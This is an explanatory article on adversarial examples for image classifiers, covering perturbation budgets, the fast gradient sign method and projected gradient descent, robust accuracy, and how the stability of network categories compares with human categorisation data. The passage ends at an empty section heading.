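# Adversarial examples and the stability of neural network categories compared with human ones

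## How a small change to an image flips a classifier's label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, to make a machine learning model mislabel it. The best-known cases are photographs. A neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts that people can hardly notice, and the network then gives it a wrong label, such as "ostrich". The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as an evasion attack, meaning an attack on a trained model.

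Adversarial examples matter for security because the same trick might work on a traffic sign or a malware scanner. They also raise a question about categories. People see the same object before and after the change, so the network, which changes its label, may never have learned the category. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) suggests something close to this, that classifiers that do very well on ordinary test images are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". Whether that follows, and whether people's categories would be any more stable under the same attack, depends largely on what the attacker does.

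### Images as points, categories as regions

To a computer, a colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Image files usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. Limits on attacks therefore tend to be fractions like 8/255, which is a change of 8 on the original scale.

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, with 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten categories, such as horse, ship and frog. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains ordinary photographs, which networks commonly take in at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

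An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers, which means 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions depending on its size. The space contains every possible image of that size, including random static. A classifier is a function that takes a point in this space and returns a probability for each category, and the label is the category with the highest probability. The labels divide the space into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of places where the label switches from one category to another.

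An adversarial example, then, is a point very near an ordinary photograph and on the wrong side of a boundary. "Very near" needs a measure, and two are standard. Write δ for the whole change and δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ for the change to each of the n numbers. Then

- the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²);
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

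The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to the image, measured in a chosen norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every number in the image by up to ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε, so the attacker can change many pixels slightly or a few pixels heavily.

Some papers report the ℓ2 norm and others the ℓ∞ norm, so it helps to be able to convert between them. A change within an ℓ∞ budget of ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√n, which it reaches when all n numbers in the image change by the full ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for classifiers under attack and adopted three budgets already common in the literature, compared below.

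| Images and budget | Numbers per image | Longest change allowed (ℓ2) | Change per number, if spread evenly | Longest distance between any two images (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 8/255 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 55 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.1 | 4/255 | 388 |

The last column is the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one. In ℓ2 terms, the ImageNet budget is more than three times as large as the CIFAR-10 one, even though it lets each number change only half as much, because an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many numbers. An ℓ2 figure therefore means little without the size of the image. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are also hard to compare directly, because neither contains the other. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a single number to change by half the full range, which the ℓ∞ budget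 forbids.

Not everyone accepts these budgets as small. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unrealistically strong because even simple detection software picks out the attacked images almost every time. This doesn't establish whether people would notice the changes.

### The first finding

In 2013 it was natural to assume that a network which labels new photographs well must at least be reliable in the immediate neighbourhood of a photograph it already labels correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the assumption by searching that neighbourhood. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choosing, they looked for the change r that would

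minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

They wanted the closest legitimate image that the network f would label l. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they approximated it using the loss. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is small when the network gives a label high probability. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l, and tuned the weight to get the smallest change that still produced the label.

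The search succeeded for every network and every image tried. It made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, label assorted photographs "ostrich" with changes that averaged 0.0065 per number (as a root mean square, over 64 images). That is less than two of the 255 steps, and on a 224 by 224 image it would give an ℓ2 length of about 2.5, well below the 6.1 in the table.

Random noise did far less damage than computed changes. For one small MNIST network, computed changes with a root mean square of 0.058 reduced accuracy to zero. On the same digits, Gaussian noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the computed changes, caused errors on 5%. The errors therefore depend on the direction of the change, not its size alone, and a random direction is almost never harmful.

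Surprisingly, images altered to fool one network can also fool others trained separately. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, trained networks on each half, and tested each network on digits altered to fool another. At their original size, the changes transferred only weakly. A network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9% of the altered digits, compared with 2.4% under random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to a root mean square of 0.1, that network's error rose to 43%. A network with a different architecture, trained on the same half as the network the changes were computed against, got 98% wrong. Random noise of that size left both error rates below 3%. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) later reported a stronger effect, in which a single pattern flips the label of most natural images and works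 across several networks.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial images might form tiny pockets, each so improbable that no test set ever includes one, yet scattered so densely that there is one next to nearly every photograph, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number. This makes transfer hard to understand, because it gives no reason for two networks to have their pockets in the same places.

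### Why thousands of tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed something much plainer. Take the simplest classifier there is, a linear one, which multiplies each of the n numbers in the image by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A high score s means one category and a low score the other. Suppose the attacker may move each number by at most ε and wants to raise the score. The best move is obvious: push a number up by ε where its weight is positive and down by ε where its weight is negative. Every term then contributes ε|wᵢ| in the same direction, and the score moves by

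ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 150,528 weights, each of size 0.001, and ε equal to 1/255, the smallest change the image file can record, the attack moves the score by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59. If the attacker instead moves every number by 1/255 but picks each direction by coin toss, most of the effects on the score cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.001 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.0015. The two changes have the same length in either norm, but the first moves the score about 388 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of dimensions.

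If the score is read as log-odds, as in logistic regression, an image that the classifier gives a 90% probability of being a cat has a score of 2.2 in favour of "cat". With a budget of 4/255, the attacker can shift the score by 2.36 (4 × 0.59), which lowers the probability to 46% and flips the label. Coin-toss noise of the same size typically shifts the score by 0.006.

A small change can flip the label even in an ordinary, well-trained model if the classifier adds up weak evidence from a great many inputs. High dimension had already been suggested as a possible cause. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides for a Carnegie Mellon reading group, records participant David Choi's suggestion that in very high dimensions most of a region's volume is close to its surface, so most points would be near some decision boundary anyway.

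Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular designs behave in a nearly linear way because that makes them easy to train. If so, the same trick should work with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient of the loss tells, for each number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little, and the algorithm that trains networks can compute it for all the numbers in one pass. The attack, which they named the fast gradient sign method, is a single step:

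x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)),

where L is the loss for the correct label y. It worked well for something so cheap. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error went to 99% error. A deep network of a type called maxout got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong, and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. (A quarter of the full range sounds like a lot. The digits are almost purely black and white, though, and people read them without difficulty.)

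The linear view also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same task all come to resemble a linear classifier fitted to the same data, then the same directions of change mislead them all. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on attacked digits that two models both got wrong. A plain linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A network whose units respond only near one particular point, and which therefore behaves much less linearly, did so 54.3% of the time. They also found that the wrong labels fill a long unbroken stretch along the gradient-sign direction, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. They noted that linearity does not account for all the shared mistakes.

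The linear explanation is wrong if it means that the network is a single linear function between a photograph and its adversarial version. Many deep networks divide the input space into pieces and are exactly linear within each piece, so one can check whether the two images fall in the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the network is more non-linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The explanation still seems right that many small coordinated changes have a larger effect than many small uncoordinated ones, by a factor that grows with the dimension of the input. Other work examines which image patterns the gradient picks out and the shape of the regions that networks assign to categories.

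### Projected gradient descent

If the slope bends, an attacker should not trust a single reading of it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did most to make it the standard attack. Each step follows the formula

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ),

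where xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection that keeps the image within the budget. In practice the attacker does the following.

1. Pick a random point within the budget around the original image x, and start there.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label y at the current image.
3. Move every number by α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
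4. Pull back any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value, so that it differs by exactly ε. Cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length instead of taking signs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this variant for the one-step attack. If the change is too large, the projection scales the whole change down to fit the budget.

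Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the typical CIFAR-10 settings of ten steps of 2/255, with the total change limited to 8/255. Four steps in one direction from the original image would reach that limit. The remaining steps let the attacker change direction when the gradient does.

To check whether PGD misses far worse images within the budget, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated worse points that following gradients would not reach.

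PGD as written above is untargeted. The attacker raises the loss of the correct label, and any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and *lowers* its loss by replacing y with that label and subtracting the step instead of adding it. The images misclassified as ostriches came from a targeted search. A targeted attack is never easier than an untargeted one, since any image that gets the chosen wrong label would also count as a success in an untargeted attack.

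### What the attacker knows

All of these gradient computations require the network itself. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or none, perhaps only the ability to send inputs and read the outputs. A black-box attacker can use transfer by training a substitute network on similar data, running PGD on the substitute, and submitting the resulting images to the target.

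How much this difference matters is clear from one CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacked images so that it would resist them. It labelled 87.3% of untouched test images correctly. Under seven-step PGD at 8/255 the results were:

| Where the attacker computed the images | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|
| On the target itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| On a copy that the researchers trained separately in the same way | 64.2% |
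| On a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Anyone who had tried only the last of these would have thought the problem nearly solved.

Assuming a white-box attacker is right for studying whether a category is stable, because a boundary can lie close to an image even if no real attacker could find it. The same assumption may be too pessimistic for a security engineer. It also makes networks hard to compare with people. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so experiments on people have to use transfer attacks, with images computed on a network, instead of the white-box attacks used on networks.

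### Robust accuracy

Researchers usually summarize a classifier's resistance to these attacks as robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. An image counts as an error if even one such change succeeds, so robust accuracy is a worst-case figure, unlike accuracy under fog or blur, which is an average.

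No one can measure a classifier's robustness exactly, because checking every possible change to an image is intractable even for very small networks. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the images whose labels don't flip. This count is an upper estimate, since a better attack might flip some of those labels. Mathematical certificates give a lower estimate, which is often far too low. Many published defences only made gradients useless to the attacker, and failed once someone designed an attack with that defence in mind. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude certain kinds of classifier from their leaderboard, such as those with zero gradients or random components, and test the rest with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. Two of these are versions of PGD, and one needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to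 break.

An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Even for the best entries, measured accuracy depends on the attack. In an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, MeanSparse has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would rank it first, but it ranks second because a different attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

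The measure rests on the assumption that no change the attacker can make within the budget alters what the picture shows. Croce and colleagues say that the budgets in the literature are meant to guarantee this, but the 8/255 budget for CIFAR-10 probably falls slightly short. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had produced against their best network and estimated, from a small study, that roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fitted its original label. A network that keeps the original label on those images is counted as robust, even though that label differs from people's judgement.

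## What it means for a category to be stable

Robust accuracy doesn't fully capture what people mean by a stable category, because a network can score well on it by keeping its label even when the attack has changed what people see. People use "stable" for at least four properties, and a classifier can have one but lack another. In the definitions below, f(x) is the label a classifier gives to image x, and h(x) is the label most people give it when they can look as long as they like.

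### Four kinds of stability

Attacks directly measure local stability. A classifier is locally stable at x if no change within the budget alters its label:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This notion of stability doesn't depend on people, or even on whether the label is right. A classifier that labels every image "horse" is perfectly stable, because no perturbation, however large, can change its label, but it is useless. It still has higher robust accuracy than an ordinary network. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are horses, so it scores 10% under any attack, while the ordinarily trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 0.00%.

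What the constant classifier lacks is matched boundaries. A classifier has these if its label changes where people's label changes and nowhere else, so that for any two images x and x′

f(x) ≠ f(x′) exactly when h(x) ≠ h(x′).

A classifier that called every cat a dog and every dog a cat would satisfy this, so we also assume that the classifier labels x correctly. It can then fail in two ways. It makes a sensitivity error if it changes its label when people would not, and an invariance error if it keeps its label when people would change theirs. Suppose the top bar of a handwritten 7 is so short and faint that a change within the budget can erase it, leaving a 1. A classifier that follows people will relabel the digit and so fail the test of local stability, while one that keeps the label "7" will pass but make an invariance error. The two standards conflict whenever the budget allows a change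 that would make people relabel the input.

Psychologists often take the stability of a category to mean repeatability, the chance that two answers to the same unchanged item will match. The answers may come from one judge on two occasions or from two judges. An ordinary network with no random components gives the same file the same label every time, so as a single judge it is more repeatable than any person. Two separately trained networks correspond to two judges. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that one network labels it "frog", and the change makes the other network do the same, their answers will be perfectly repeatable even though each one is a sensitivity error.

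Finally, a category can be selective, meaning that a classifier confidently assigns an image to it only if people would too. A classifier might correctly label every real photograph of a frog, under every change within the budget, and still label a square of green static "frog" with 99% confidence. Selectivity would follow from matched boundaries if one checked every possible pair of images and let people answer "none of these". But nobody can check every pair, and tests that stay close to ordinary photographs never include the static.

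### The argument from adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues' remark that classifiers are not learning the true underlying concepts suggests an argument in four steps:

1. Small computed changes flip a network's label.
2. The same changes leave people's labels alone.
3. A category that flips under changes people ignore is less stable than theirs.
4. So the network has not learned the human category.

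Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes to the input could flip the labels of every network they tried. A single network that kept its labels under the strongest attacks anyone could design would disprove the claim that this is true of all deep networks. Its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under attack, would have to be close to its ordinary accuracy when the attacks are limited to changes that people regard as small. It would also have to be more accurate than a classifier that gives every input the same label, since that classifier's labels never change.

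The definition of an adversarial example does not guarantee that people's labels are stable. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, which is different from a departure from human judgement. If the definition required a departure from human judgement, nobody could make an adversarial example for a person, even in principle. The paper gives the example of a model that judges whether numbers are prime. We want the model to give the correct answer, regardless of what a hurried person would guess.

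Photographs are harder, because an altered photograph is no longer a picture of any real scene, so its true category is unclear. Elsayed and colleagues assume that the change is too small to alter the true class, and count an attacked image as misclassified if its label differs from the one people gave the original. The standard budgets rest on the same assumption. Step 2 turns it into a claim about what people do, which experiments can check. The claim would fail if people who saw attacked images moved towards the attacker's label more often than people who saw other changes of the same size. Elsayed and colleagues found an effect of this kind when people saw pictures for about a fifteenth of a second. The claim would also fail, less interestingly, wherever the attack had really turned the picture into something else.

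Calling the network's category *less stable* requires a comparison with the human one, but the evidence so far covers only changes computed to fool a network. Changes that flip people's labels and leave the network's alone would count as evidence that the human category is unstable. If those changes were equally small and equally common, neither category would be less stable than the other, though they would be unstable in different directions.

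The conclusion doesn't need that comparison. If f changes between two images and h does not, then f and h are different functions, and the network's category does not contain the same images as the human one. It is less clear whether the network has *learned* the human category, since having a concept doesn't require applying it perfectly. Someone who mistakes a coil of rope for a snake in the dark still knows what a snake is. So the conclusion would be doubtful if the flips came from a fault in how networks process fine pixel detail, and an engineer could repair that fault without changing what the network had learned about cats. It would be better supported if the attack exploited the patterns that the network uses to recognise cats.

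### How consistent people are

People's categories are not especially stable when measured by repeatability, although the argument relies on them as a fixed standard. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave thirty Princeton students 540 pairs, such as apple–fruit, and asked them in two sessions whether each item belonged to the category. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was. The students who judged membership agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers on clear members (a chair as furniture) and clear outsiders (a cucumber as furniture), but they disagreed with one another and changed their own answers on items in between, such as bookends.

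*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that, overall, 17% of the answers differed from the majority's, and students reversed themselves on 12% of the questions after a month. It also cites a replication with figures of 19% and 10%. Noba's introductory text *Categories and Concepts* puts the reversal rate for borderline items at up to 22%, though it gives the gap between sessions as two weeks.

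In a similar test by Verheyen and colleagues, sixty first-year students in Leuven judged 132 items, most of them borderline, and judged them again about a month later. They changed their answers on 16% of the questions about everyday categories (fish, sports and tools) and on 19% of those about improvised ones, such as things you rescue from a burning house. Only eight items had no changed answers, and all eight were clear members of their categories, such as goldfish, tennis and hammer.

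Verheyen's team found that when people classify the same item differently on different occasions, they may be switching tests as well as varying how much evidence they demand, which had been the usual explanation. For example, chess is a sport if sports are competitive games, but hardly one if they require physical effort. The team used a statistical model to group students by which items they favoured, and 73% of the students changed group between sessions for at least one of the six categories. That figure probably overstates how often people switch in general, because the researchers deliberately chose categories that had split earlier respondents into two camps.

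Judgements of typicality also vary. In *The Instability of Graded Structure* (1987), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou reviewed experiments in which people rated how good an example each item was of its category. Two people's ratings typically correlated at only 0.3 to 0.6, and one person's ratings on two occasions at about 0.8. Comparing the averages of whole groups smooths out the differences between individuals. According to *Barsalou* (2012), a blog summary of the chapter, other researchers had made this kind of comparison and reported correlations of around 0.9, which made typicality look like a fixed property of the category.

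It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that membership shifts just as freely. A person can change their mind about whether a robin or a sparrow is the better example of a bird without ever doubting that both are birds. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, proposes a simple model of how the two kinds of judgement fit together. Each item has some similarity s to the category. Typicality rises steadily with s, whereas the probability that someone accepts the item as a member follows an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

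P(member) = Φ((s − t) / σ),

where t is the threshold, σ is how much judgements vary around it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An item half a σ above the threshold gets a "yes" 69% of the time, and an item three σ above it gets one 99.9% of the time. Past that point more similarity makes the item more typical but has almost no effect on membership. The curve closely matches McCloskey and Glucksberg's data for 482 items in 17 categories.

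The model also gives a rough idea of how much people disagree with each other and how much with themselves. If each person's answer were a fresh random draw from the same curve, half of people would change their answer when asked again about an item that had split them evenly, but the reported rate of change for borderline items is at most 22%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from people drawing the line in different places and mostly keeping it there, which fits Barsalou's finding that people agree with themselves more than with each other.

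### Disagreement over photographs

These experiments used words, and many of the categories were broad ones like furniture. Image classifiers sort photographs, mostly into narrower categories such as horse or ship. CIFAR-10H allows a closer comparison because it contains human answers for all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues recruited 2,571 people online. Each person sorted 200 images into the ten categories by clicking on a label, as quickly and accurately as they could but with no time limit. An obvious picture came up every 20 trials to check attention, and the researchers dropped 14 people who got too many of these wrong. That left 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image.

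People agreed on the labels of most CIFAR-10H images. *Scaling and Disagreements* compares several datasets with multiple annotators and finds the highest observed agreement in CIFAR-10H, where 92% of pairs of answers to the same item matched. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scores each image by how uncertain its label is, based on people's answers, and more than 80% of the images score below 0.1. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) found in *Capturing human categorization of natural images* that people most often confused similar categories: dogs with cats, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks.

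Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small. People make so few errors on sharp photographs of distinct categories that fifty answers per image would reveal very little. Much of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H therefore comes from blur. A blurred animal might be a cat or a dog, but nobody thinks it is a bit of both. People lack the evidence to decide, although the boundary between the categories is fairly sharp. By contrast, people can see an olive perfectly well and still not know whether to call it a fruit, because the boundary of that category is itself vague.

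People's disagreement still carries information, apparently about how the categories relate to one another, that a single label leaves out. Peterson's team trained networks on the full spread of human answers instead of a single correct label per image. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set less similar to the training images (with ibexes as the deer, for example). The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong.

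Disagreement among people also limits how well any model can match them. Suppose nine people in ten call a picture a cat and the tenth calls it a dog. Two people picked at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always gives the majority answer will match a random person 90% of the time. This is the human noise ceiling, which no model can exceed unless it has information about the particular person.

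Researchers have to estimate the ceiling from a handful of answers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) showed 1,008 computer-generated images to 60 people, with ten people choosing between two labels for each image. They predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine and were right 85.9% of the time, which gives a lower estimate of the ceiling. Including the person's own vote in the majority raised this to 88.1%, an upper estimate because each person then helps to predict themselves. A model that matched individual people 86% of the time on these images would therefore be close to the ceiling. The ceiling is probably higher for clear photographs, because the researchers generated these images to make networks disagree, and some of them are ambiguous to people too.

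### Vague borders and flips on clear cases

People contradict themselves on about one in eight questions about category membership, so one could argue that a network should not be faulted for sometimes changing its answer.

The trouble with this defence is that people waver on some items, such as bookends and olives, but are steady on others, such as chairs. If adversarial attacks worked only on images that people also find doubtful, the two kinds of instability would look much alike. This can be checked on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack at 8/255 reduces an ordinary network to 0.00% accuracy on the same test images that people labelled for CIFAR-10H. The attack therefore succeeds on the large majority of images that people label with little disagreement, as well as on the ambiguous minority.

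When no one is attacking it, an ordinary network makes errors more like people's. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* reports that as networks become more accurate, the images they still get wrong tend to be ones whose human labels are uncertain. A good network seems to struggle with roughly the same images as people do, and it fails reliably on clear pictures only when someone attacks it.

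In Hampton's model, a person can reverse their judgment of a borderline item after only a small change in the threshold or in how similar the item seems that day. A change of that size would not affect the judgment of an item far above the threshold. An attack on a clear case moves the network's similarity score across the boundary without changing the similarity people perceive. For example, the linear classifier's confidence in "cat" fell from 90% to 46% under changes of 4/255. The fault lies in what the network measures as similarity, even though its threshold may be steady.

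People tend to be slower and less sure about borderline items, which gives them some warning that their answer may not hold. By contrast, the maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

A vague border may not be a defect. Philosophers and psychologists often hold that two people can disagree about a borderline case without either being wrong, which they call faultless disagreement. Verheyen and colleagues suggest that keeping several versions of a category in mind can be efficient, as with fish in the zoological sense and fish as seafood, though it may make memories and judgements of truth less reliable. But it is hard to think of a purpose for which "frog" is the better name for an unmistakable cat, so the human reversals do little to excuse the network's errors on clear cases. They do rule out the careless argument that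 people have sharp, fixed categories and that any instability counts against a network.

### Attacks that nobody can run on a person

A more serious objection is that people and networks have not faced the same test. An attacker can use a network's gradients to find a small change to an image that makes the network misclassify it, but can't do the same with a person. Reznik and colleagues report that the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that biological vision may have adversarial weaknesses of its own, specific to each individual, which stay hidden because it is so difficult to target one particular observer. A faint pattern might make one person, and nobody else, see a cat as a frog, but experimenters have no good way to look for it.

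The robust network that Mądry and colleagues trained gives a rough idea of how much a weaker test might miss. Its accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points on adversarial images computed on an ordinary network, but by 37.3 points on images computed on the robust network itself.

Human eyesight also complicates the comparison, because it is sharp only near the centre of gaze. A change made of fine detail towards the edge of a picture may never get past the retina. Elsayed's team mention a well-known example, a panda that a network labels a gibbon, in which the change is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record. In that case the change never reaches the person, so their answer of "panda" doesn't show that they resisted it. Linguists and psychologists have long separated competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they manage to do under particular conditions. The psychologist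 Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. Some of the gap between people and networks might therefore come from differences in how they take in images and in the attackers they face, rather than in their categories.

The usual reply is that the network still misclassifies images that people get right, such as an attacked photograph that people call a cat and the network calls a frog, even if other, undiscovered images might fool people. This shows that the network's category and the human one contain different images, but not that the network's is less stable. Which is less stable depends also on how many images fool people but not the network, and nobody knows how to search for those.

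One way to make the comparison more even is to drop the targeted attack on both sides. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 robust networks on images generated using other networks, so the images were not aimed at the 17 networks or at the people. The networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. However, the images came from a search for disagreements between similar networks, so they may still have been harder for networks than for people. Reznik and colleagues also accept that they cannot tell whether individual people have hidden weaknesses.

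The other way is to attack networks by transfer alone, as people are attacked. Elsayed and colleagues computed changes of 32 of the 255 steps (40 in one part of the experiment) on ten networks and tested them on two held-out networks. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the images. The researchers chose the smaller size because they judged that a person with unlimited time would still see the original category. Networks therefore seem to do much worse than people when both are attacked by transfer. But the two held-out networks had similar designs and training images to the ten, whereas a human brain is far less similar to them. That difference could explain some of people's apparent stability.

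## Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that standard attacks flip labels by altering the patterns a network uses to tell cats from frogs, and not just by exploiting a separate flaw. According to the paper, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people never notice. Training rewards a network only for correct labels, so a pattern that looks like static to people counts for as much as a tail or ears if it predicts the label equally well.

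### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two categories, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

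where E is the average over images x and their labels y. In words, the feature tends to be positive for one category and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A feature is robust if it still points to the correct category on average after an attacker makes the most damaging change to each image within a set limit. A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but the attacker can make it point to the wrong category on average.

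Suppose that telling cats from dogs depends on two independent measurements, each normally distributed within each class. The strong measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint one averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker may move each measurement by up to 0.2.

| | Strong measurement | Faint measurement |
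|---|---|---|
| Usefulness on ordinary pictures | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.57 | −0.89 |
| Accuracy if used alone | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy if used alone, under attack | 78.8% | 2.3% |

The best classifier for these pictures adds the two measurements, giving the faint one 40 times as much weight as the other. It gets 98.7% of ordinary pictures right, but only 7.6% under attack. It is fragile because this weighting makes the best use of the evidence, not because of a fault in its training.

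Ilyas and colleagues prove a result of this kind for two bell-shaped clouds of points. The vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance: the attacker's budget is set in pixel values, while the classifier's output in effect depends on the size of a change in standard deviations. In the example, a change of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation for the strong measurement and four standard deviations for the faint one. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument explains how thousands of tiny changes add up, but it works for any weights, including meaningless ones. Ilyas and colleagues add the claim that the weights respond to real patterns in the photographs.

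### Training without the fragile patterns

If non-robust features cause adversarial vulnerability, a network trained without them should be harder to fool. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to filter them out of CIFAR-10 images.

1. They trained a robust network by adversarial training, which means training on images attacked anew at each step, with their original labels.
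2. They took a training image x, say of a frog, and recorded g(x), the activity in the layer just before the robust network's output.
3. They took another training image at random, whatever its category, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to make its activity in that layer match the frog's, by minimising ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂.
4. They labelled the result xᵣ "frog" and did the same for every other training image.
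5. They trained a new network on these rebuilt images in the ordinary way, with no attacks, and tested it on ordinary test images.

Because the starting image is random, whatever it contributes has no connection with the label "frog". The only patterns left that predict the label should therefore be those the robust network responds to. As a control, the researchers also rebuilt the images using a standard network as the filter.

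| Training images | Training method | Accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with a standard network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Under the smaller perturbation budget, ordinary training gives 4.49% accuracy under attack when the network is trained on the original images and 48.20% when it is trained on the rebuilt ones. The training method is the same in both cases, so the vulnerability must come partly from the images.

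It is less clear how much of the vulnerability comes from the data, because the network trained on the rebuilt images is far less robust than the one used to filter them. Some of the gap arises because the rebuilt images look unlike ordinary ones. When the rebuilding started from random noise, accuracy under the smaller attack budget was 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on ordinary ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment and tested the new network with AutoAttack. Its accuracy was only 12.37% under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10. They concluded that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

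### Learning from images with the wrong labels

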